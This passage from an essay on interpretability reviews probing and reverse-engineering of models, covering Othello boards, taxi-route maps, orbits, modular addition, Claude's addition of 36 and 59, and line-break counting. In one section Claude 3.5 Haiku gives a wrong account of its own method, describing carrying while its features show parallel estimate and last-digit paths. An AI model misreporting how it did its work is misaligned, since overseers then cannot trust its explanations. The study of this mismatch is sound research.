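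*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects that random labels make the control task unnatural. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. If it were, the probe should learn them equally well from any activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels with the help of the activations, so memorising counts against a probe.

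Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by recognising an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. The researchers therefore trained one set of control probes on random labels for each position, and another on real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

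Even a highly selective probe leaves open whether the model uses the information.

### A board that the training data never described

The best-known case of both decoding and intervention is a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore alter squares far from the new disc.

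In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of GPT to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts list only the squares on which the players placed discs, without rules, colours or pictures of the board. The network started with an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 playable squares, so nothing indicated that C4 is next to B4. Most of the experiments used a network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

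The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible first moves and trained another network without the games that opened with it, a quarter of all possible games. That network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to determine whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, while nonlinear probes got as low as 1.7%. On a network with random weights, nonlinear probes had error rates of at least 25%, so the probes were not working out the position of the discs from the moves by themselves.

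This experiment supports the claim about where the knowledge comes from more clearly than almost any result from a large language model. Nothing in the network's training data stated that there was a board, yet an observer could read the position of the discs from its activations.

### Why the edits matter more

The network's representation of the board could still have been a by-product that had no effect on its predictions. In Millière and Buckner's terms, the probe shows that the representation meets the information condition, but not that it meets the use condition. Li and colleagues tested the use condition by editing the board state represented in the network's activations.

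Suppose a white disc is on E6. The researchers chose a new board B′ with a black disc there and changed the activations x in small steps:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust weights, but this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations. After an edit at a single layer, later layers partly restored the true position from information about earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit at several successive layers.

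Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. In 1,000 test cases, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors compared with the legal moves on the new board. Editing the activations to represent the new board reduced the average to 0.12. Li and colleagues also edited the activations to represent positions that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

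An edit that only damaged the network would have made its predictions worse, and would probably not have produced the right set of legal moves for a different board. The impossible positions are especially informative, because the network cannot have memorised the moves that follow them. The result also fits Davies's requirement of a causal common factor, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and one representation of that position affects what the network predicts next.

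### A simpler description of the same board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they used the wrong categories, not because the network encoded the board in a complicated way. When they trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

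The network predicts moves for both players, so it is efficient to treat every turn the same way. A disc's colour then depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), and on whose turn it is. If black moves on odd turns, a disc is black when it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the right answer in all four cases, which explains why only a nonlinear probe could recover the colours.

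The new categories also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction v, scaled by a number α, to the activations:

x′ = x + αv

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc from the board and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks some piece of knowledge, because the observer may have looked for it under the wrong description. Budding points out that people describe internal structures with the concepts they happen to have, and this applies to failed probes as well as successful ones.

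The network's internal board also doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct set of legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network may use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the internal board worked in these late positions too, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably combines several methods.

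Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and different models learned very similar features. The finding does not depend on the one small network that Li and colleagues trained, though all this evidence comes from a game with exact rules.

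### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave ordinary language models from the Llama 2 family the names of places around the world, saved the activations, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They trained other probes to predict dates, such as when a historical figure died or when a newspaper published a headline. In the worldwide test, the probe on the largest model accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used to train it. Results for locations within New York City were much worse.

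A probe could score well on a world map even if the model represented only which country each place was in. Most of the variation in coordinates is between countries and continents, and the probe could learn each country's position from its training data, which included the coordinates of other places in the same country.

Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving whole countries or regions out of the probe's training data. The probe then placed them much less accurately, though it still tended to put them in roughly the right direction relative to other places. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the models had learned spatial features and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

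The source of the knowledge also differs from that in the Othello case. Web text often states where cities are and when people lived. The models may have arranged these facts in a map-like way, but they did not have to infer them from data that never mentioned them.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Behavioural tests left open whether a model can tell that a single sentence is ungrammatical without comparing it to another. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) investigated this with linear probes in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books, and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probes learned to separate the originals from the copies using the model's activations at the end of each sentence.

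The researchers then tested the probe on standard collections of test sentences, including BLiMP and CoLA, whose errors are subtler. One of the BLiMP sentences is "The cats licked itself". For standalone sentences, they calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence received a higher score than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the model's own sentence probabilities, adjusted for length, as the comparison:

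| Test | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, minimal pairs | About 84% correct | 78% correct |
| BLiMP, standalone sentences | 0.76 | About 0.60 |
| CoLA, standalone sentences | About 0.81 | About 0.69 |

The probe's advantage over sentence probability was larger on standalone BLiMP sentences, where differences in meaning make probabilities hard to compare. On minimal pairs, the probe was right more often than sentence probability for subject-verb agreement (94% against 82%) but less often for ellipsis, where speakers leave out words (78% against 86%).

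A probe trained only on English also outperformed sentence probability on most tests in six other languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.74 in Swedish and 0.58 in Russian, compared with 0.65 and 0.46 for sentence probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, sentence probability scored higher, with 84% compared with the probe's 77%.

The probe's own training might explain some of its success. It cannot have passed these tests by memorising which words are ungrammatical, because the two sentences of a minimal pair contain nearly the same words, and the errors differed from those in its training. But it could have learned to detect anything unexpected. To check this, Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility. The probe did substantially worse than sentence probability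 on these pairs, which suggests that it responds more to grammar than to meaning.

The researchers' labels still supplied the two categories, good and bad sentences, so the result does not show that the model itself distinguishes them. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained probes on randomly chosen units rather than on random labels. These probes also did fairly well, so the signal is spread widely through the network, although about ten carefully selected units were enough for a good probe. Because the study relies on decoding, it does not show whether the model uses this signal when generating text.

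### Depth and three-dimensional structure

People can see which objects in a flat photograph are closer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, 2023) examines whether this depth information is present in the activations of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates an image from a text description by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The model learned from captioned images, without depth measurements.

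Linear probes could recover the depth of each part of the scene and the boundary between the main object and its background. This information appeared early, when the unfinished image still looked like noise to a person. When Chen and colleagues edited the internal representation of the foreground, for instance by shifting it sideways, the object in the finished image moved accordingly. As with Othello, the edit shows that the model uses a representation of the scene to produce its output.

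The scenes in generated images do not exist, so the researchers had no true depths to use as labels. They instead used estimates from another network that predicts depth from a single picture, so the probe learned to reproduce that network's estimates, including any errors. Some of the score could also come from how pictures are usually laid out, since the ground near the bottom edge is usually closer than whatever is at the top.

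Judging depth from one viewpoint is only part of understanding a three-dimensional object. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani et al., 2024) compared a range of vision models on two kinds of test. In the first, trained probes predicted the depth and orientation of visible surfaces. Stable Diffusion did well, as did DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. Models trained to match images with captions did worse.

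In the second kind of test, the researchers showed a model the same object or scene from two viewpoints and compared the two sets of activations directly to find matching points. This worked for most models when the viewpoints were close together, but accuracy fell sharply as the angle between them grew. A model might recognise that two patches show a chair leg but confuse one leg with another.

The depth probes were nonlinear networks that combined activations from several layers, so they could have computed some of the depth themselves. The matching test compared activations directly, without a trained probe. The models' failures on this test suggest that they represent the surfaces visible in one view better than they represent a stable object seen from several sides. A more powerful probe might still have found information about the whole object that direct comparison missed.

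### Routes without a coherent map

Even an accurate probe can make a model seem to know more than it does. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as north or southeast, but no map. Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from slightly altered shortest routes, and others from random walks.

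Predicting a legal next turn is a weak test of whether a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

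They therefore compared whole continuations of a route. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. Their first measure tests whether a network treats such routes alike. The second tests whether it recognises which continuations are legal from one place but not from another.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded by a linear probe | Same place treated alike | Different places distinguished |
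|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk network generated. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors did not explain these features, because a map reconstructed from true routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to Manhattan's real street map.

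The network trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, and its rate dropped to 51% only when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

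### A good map and a poor sense of position

The conclusion that the random-walk network had an incoherent map no longer looks secure. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan inside that network. They attribute the network's mistakes to losing track of its location.

They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on held-out data. To test the streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection into the activations, gave the network a move such as north, and looked at which intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. When they changed the encoded position to a place beside the destination, the network predicted the move that would finish the journey from there.

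The network has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into far fewer dimensions, so the directions representing them overlap. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, noise can activate the wrong one, and the network may predict a turn that is legal there but not at its actual position. This was more likely in Vafa's tests because the journeys were much longer than those in training. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise, the probability of illegal moves fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

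They also re-examined pairs of routes that lead to the same place. In all 146 pairs, they could read the correct intersection from the activations at the end of both routes, including 94 pairs that had failed Vafa's test. The network had represented both routes as ending at the same place, and its errors came later, during the long continuations.

This is good evidence that poor performance can hide an accurate representation. Someone who knows a city well may also lose track of where she is in the back of a taxi. But the internal map isn't perfect, since nearly a quarter of the streets failed the strictest test. Beckmann and colleagues also studied the network trained on random walks, which had already done best on Vafa's measures. The networks trained on shortest routes did far worse on them and may have no comparable map.

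What a network is trained to predict also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on the same random walks, but had it predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map researchers reconstructed from its routes was more consistent with the real Manhattan than the ordinary network's was.

### Orbits without Newton's law

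Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether what a network has learned carries over to a new task. They trained a network on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation,

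F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

which gives the force F between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r, where G is a constant.

If the network had based its predictions on masses, distances and velocities, it should have needed few examples to learn the force. The researchers fine-tuned it on some true forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). They found Newton's law when they used a comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities.

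They found a similar failure in Othello. They fine-tuned networks to predict arbitrary properties of the board and tested whether the networks gave the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer without that training. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards.

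This result can be consistent with the earlier editing experiments, because a network can use a representation of the board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something new. Evans thought tacit states differ from beliefs in this way, because they serve only a narrow purpose. Still, the result counts against calling such a representation a general understanding of the game.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa's team had set it up. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space. A linear probe on the embeddings of these symbols accounted for only 86% of the variation in true position. Liu and colleagues point out that without accurate positions, the network could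 not calculate the distances it needed to calculate forces.

They found that fewer bins or more data improved the spatial map, and that networks could do without bins if training included some noise to make them robust. A network given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse to the orbit, much as Johannes Kepler had done, while one given only the most recent positions developed representations of Newtonian forces.

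Ordinary networks can learn something like Newton's law under favourable conditions. But restricting a network to recent positions builds in the fact from mechanics that the next position depends only on the present state of motion. Liu and colleagues explain why the first network failed and how to correct it. Their results support Vafa's warning that nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee the right underlying structure.

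### Form and content

A decoded board looks like a picture partly because researchers draw it as one. The Othello probes classify each of the 64 squares separately, and their outputs could equally well be written as a list of sentences such as "the disc on E6 is mine". To show that the network's format is map-like, researchers need evidence that relations between its internal states mirror relations on the board. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this, since the probe directions for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, but a fainter grid appeared even in a network with random weights.

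The case is stronger for the taxi network, whose internal states follow the real streets from one intersection to the next. Beckmann and colleagues argue that it meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representing a world: its states share the structure of the streets, and the network uses that structure. But the map is unusual in that intersections with the same legal turns have more similar representations than intersections that are close together. Its arrangement therefore reflects what a driver can do at each place more than where the place is.

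A depth map also differs from a sentence in that it varies continuously across the scene. Some of this form comes from the network's design, which keeps activations for different parts of an image in separate positions, but Stable Diffusion had to learn how far away each part is.

All of these states have propositional content. A depth map may place a chair behind a wall when the chair is actually in front of it, and an edited Othello network predicts moves for a board that differs from the actual one. These are mistakes, and on Chalmers's view a map-like state that can be mistaken has propositional content. A depth map contains more detail than anyone would put into words, but a long enough list of distances would state all of it.

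One direction that Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network's activations does lack this kind of content. It controls whether the network produces wandering routes, like the random walks it was trained on, or direct routes to the destination. No setting of this direction is true or false of Manhattan. It is a disposition, like the student models' preference for owls, and it affects how the network uses its knowledge of the streets without adding to that knowledge.

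## Reverse-engineered procedures inside models

A probe can show that a network holds information, but a skill also depends on what the network does with that information. The Othello probes, for instance, recover the board but don't show how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures from a network's weights and activations.

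Reverse-engineering a procedure usually has four parts. Researchers propose an algorithm that would produce the behaviour, such as the carrying method children learn for addition. They look for parts of the network that could perform each step. They intervene on those parts to see whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. Finally, they check the network's mistakes, because different methods tend to produce different ones. For example, someone who adds column by column and forgets to carry will answer 85 to 36 + 59, a mistake that someone who counts up from 59 is unlikely to make.

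### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood example is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero once they reach a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. One way to get this answer is to turn each number into an angle. Each hour takes up 30° of the dial, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of the 3.

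In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

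From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network uses the clock method. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two angles, it has to combine their coordinates according to two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

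Here w is the angle of a single step, which is 30° on the 12-hour dial. The coordinates are (−0.87, −0.50) for 7 and (−0.50, −0.87) for 8. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, so the answer is 3.

To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

On the dial, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on one circle, a neighbour of the right answer could score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network therefore uses five circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. Numbers that are close together on one circle are far apart on another, and only the right answer scores highest on all five.

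The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The numbers that represent the inputs vary in regular waves, almost entirely at six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of these. Of the 512 units in the feedforward layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activations with the values from the formulas, accuracy did not change. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies from the output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

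They also followed the network through training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the clock mechanism grew while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed, because the memorised answers were still there. Accuracy improved suddenly when training removed those answers, since training penalised large weights and the clock method needs smaller ones. For a while, then, the network contained both a memorised list and a shared mechanism, which Budding's toy example treats as alternatives.

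An image model can also learn this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to do modular addition on pictures of numbers. The generator represents the pictures as periodic features and combines these features using the same trigonometric identities.

### The same answers by a different method

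Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. Both got every answer right and placed the numbers on circles, but only one used the clock method.

The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a standard transformer can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in the second kind of network so that it could not vary with the input, and this network learned to average the two points instead.

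The average of two points is the point midway between them. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies near the edge of the circle at 225°. The midpoint of 5 and 10 is also at 225° but close to the centre, and the midpoint of 0 and 3 lies on the other side, at 45°. All three pairs add up to 3, and all three midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, which gives the method its name. Its score has one more factor than the clock's:

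score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 and 8, 0.26 for 5 and 10, and zero for two numbers directly opposite each other on the dial. For example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. On a single circle, the pizza method cannot distinguish such pairs.

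This weakness does not show in the complete network, because it uses several circles and two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. Zhong and colleagues therefore restricted each network to one circle at a time. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the restricted pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

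This is a case of Quine's problem in which both methods exist and someone has found out which network uses which. The networks gave identical answers, so the answers alone could not have shown which method each one used. But there was already a clue in the scores behind the answers: even in the complete pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were.

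Seemingly minor design choices can determine which method a network uses. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and some may have combined the two. Many networks used neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these for later work. So even for a very simple arithmetic task, explaining how one network works does not show how another does.

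### How Claude added 36 and 59

Language models learn addition from text, although nobody designed them to add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers.

A single unit in a large model often responds to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million artificial units that are easier to interpret. These units are called features. One feature might respond to sums whose answer ends in 5. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

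For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths running in parallel:

- **Approximate size.** Features for adding something near 57 led to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and this led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 led to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and this led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The first path resembles an estimate, and the second works like a memorized addition table. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

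The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 in that conversation showed the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model's training. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in text, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights improved its predictions, and nothing in training made its explanation match its method.

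Like Polanyi's cyclist, who has an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance, the model gives a wrong account of its own method, but its account is partly right. The method it describes and the one it uses both add 6 and 9 to get the last digit, so the error is in the tens and the carrying. This example is also just one exchange about one sum. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their published cases are a biased sample of successes.

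The model also uses its addition features in other contexts, which is more impressive than doing the sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation that began at minute 6 would end, given that earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was active again on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The reference doesn't state a sum, so the model had to determine that one was needed and which numbers to add.

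The model can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 made the model more likely to write "9", but features for the type of expression passed the 9 on to a multiplication, and the model answered 27.

### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Two studies of smaller, open models reached conclusions that at first look incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers below 100. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that all three use a form of the clock method, with each number represented as a point on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase:

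B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows with the number. The pairs after it place the number on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle for 10 gives the last digit, and the circle for 2 shows whether the number is even.

To test whether GPT-J uses this curve, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the point on the helix for the right one. Each point is defined by only nine values, but the replacement raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's actual activations for the right number. A polynomial curve that also used nine values raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result does not come from a helix being able to fit any data.

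They traced the rest of the procedure through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention in layers 9 to 14 copies the two helices to the end of the sum, the feedforward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and later layers turn it into a number. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses the same identities as Nanda's network.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this account fairly well. When it gave a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. Errors in carrying would produce a similar pattern, but mistakes of −10 were not significantly more common in sums that required carrying.

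A model could do ordinary addition without circles by placing the numbers along a line, but it would have to place them very precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line in GPT-J that fitted the numbers almost perfectly. For sums up to 100, adding positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but concluded that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. Most of a model's success comes from about 200 units in each middle and late layer, and each unit follows a simple rule, or heuristic. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to different properties,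 such as an even first number. Each rule is too crude to give the answer alone, but many of them raise the score of the correct answer, 158.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units in Llama 3 8B to such rules, then switched off the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Switching off units from several of the rules that applied to a particular sum lowered accuracy much more. The sums the model got wrong had slightly more applicable units than the sums it got right, but those units gave the correct answer less support. The researchers had guessed instead that the model fails when too few rules apply.

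| | Parallel paths | Helix | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| Method | Combine a rough size with an exact last digit | Combine two helices into a third | Add up the support from many simple rules |
| Main intervention | Replace one feature with another | Replace activations with points on the helix | Switch off the units that follow a rule |
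| Main gap | One worked sum and selected cases | The combining step | Rules that people chose in advance |

The accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that takes input from the circle with period 10 will respond to every sum that ends in a particular digit, so it will look like a heuristic when examined alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of GPT-J's most important units vary periodically in this way. The approximate size and last digit that Claude computes also have counterparts in both other accounts.

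Researchers still disagree about whether the model represents the whole answer before it chooses a number, as the helix account requires. The evidence for such a representation is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where Kantamneni and Tegmark think additional algorithms are likely. Nikankin and colleagues examined a Llama model most closely. Neither study settles how models add longer numbers, because both used numbers short enough to be one token, and a model that reads each digit separately might work differently.

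### Counting characters without seeing them

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to predict where lines end in text with lines of a fixed width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings. A person writing by hand can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, and nothing in a token shows how wide it would be on the page.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues tested the model on prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it placed line breaks correctly with high probability. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, which ends with "also called", is 42 characters long. The word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line.

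To do this, the model has to count the characters, infer the limit from earlier lines, work out how much room is left and compare that with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found parts of the network that carry out each step.

The count lies on a curve that twists through six dimensions of the activations. Ten features are each active along one stretch of the curve. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65, so a count of 50 activates both. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells in mice that respond when the animal is in a particular location. The stretches get wider as the count increases, much as animals perceive larger numbers less precisely. The model's count also seems to be rough, since probes trained to read it were typically off by about five characters.

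A second curve represents the width of the line. Some attention units rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when a certain number of characters remains. Several of these units, with different offsets, together give a good estimate of how many characters are left. The model represents the room left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate words that fit from words that don't.

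An intervention confirmed that the model uses the count. If μ(c) is the average activation at count c, the researchers changed the activation x at the end of the line to

x′ = x − μ(42) + μ(c)

and the model broke the line as if it already contained c characters. A change in just the six dimensions of the curve was enough. When they removed those dimensions altogether, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, which they call "visual illusions".

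Finding the right quantities took some luck. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes at first because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent separately. They found the count only after looking at the graph of features. The first linear probes for the Othello board had failed for a similar reason.

The curve also fits less well over a wider range of counts. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a helix accounted for 69% of the variation in a model's representation of counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. Such a mechanism may therefore hold mainly for line lengths common in the training text.

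The model learned to track the character count from text that shows where lines end but almost never states how many characters came before. The count can be wrong, as the Othello board representation can, so its content is still propositional.

### A vector that stands for a task

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it will usually write "small", although nobody has asked for opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention units carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector. To use it elsewhere, they add the vector v to the activations h in a new prompt:

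h′ = h + v

The model still tends to carry out the task when the new prompt is a single word or ordinary prose with no examples. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that these vectors still work when the wording of the prompt varies, and uses the technique to test whether models can apply what they have learned about negation to unfamiliar sentences.

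Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about which outputs are possible, but that this information was not enough to reconstruct a working vector. Function vectors therefore seem to do more than make certain words more likely, which is all that some of the steering vectors for risk-taking seemed to do. A vector that only favoured the names of capitals, for example, would not pick out the capital of France. To some extent, Todd and colleagues could also add vectors together to produce one for a more complex task.

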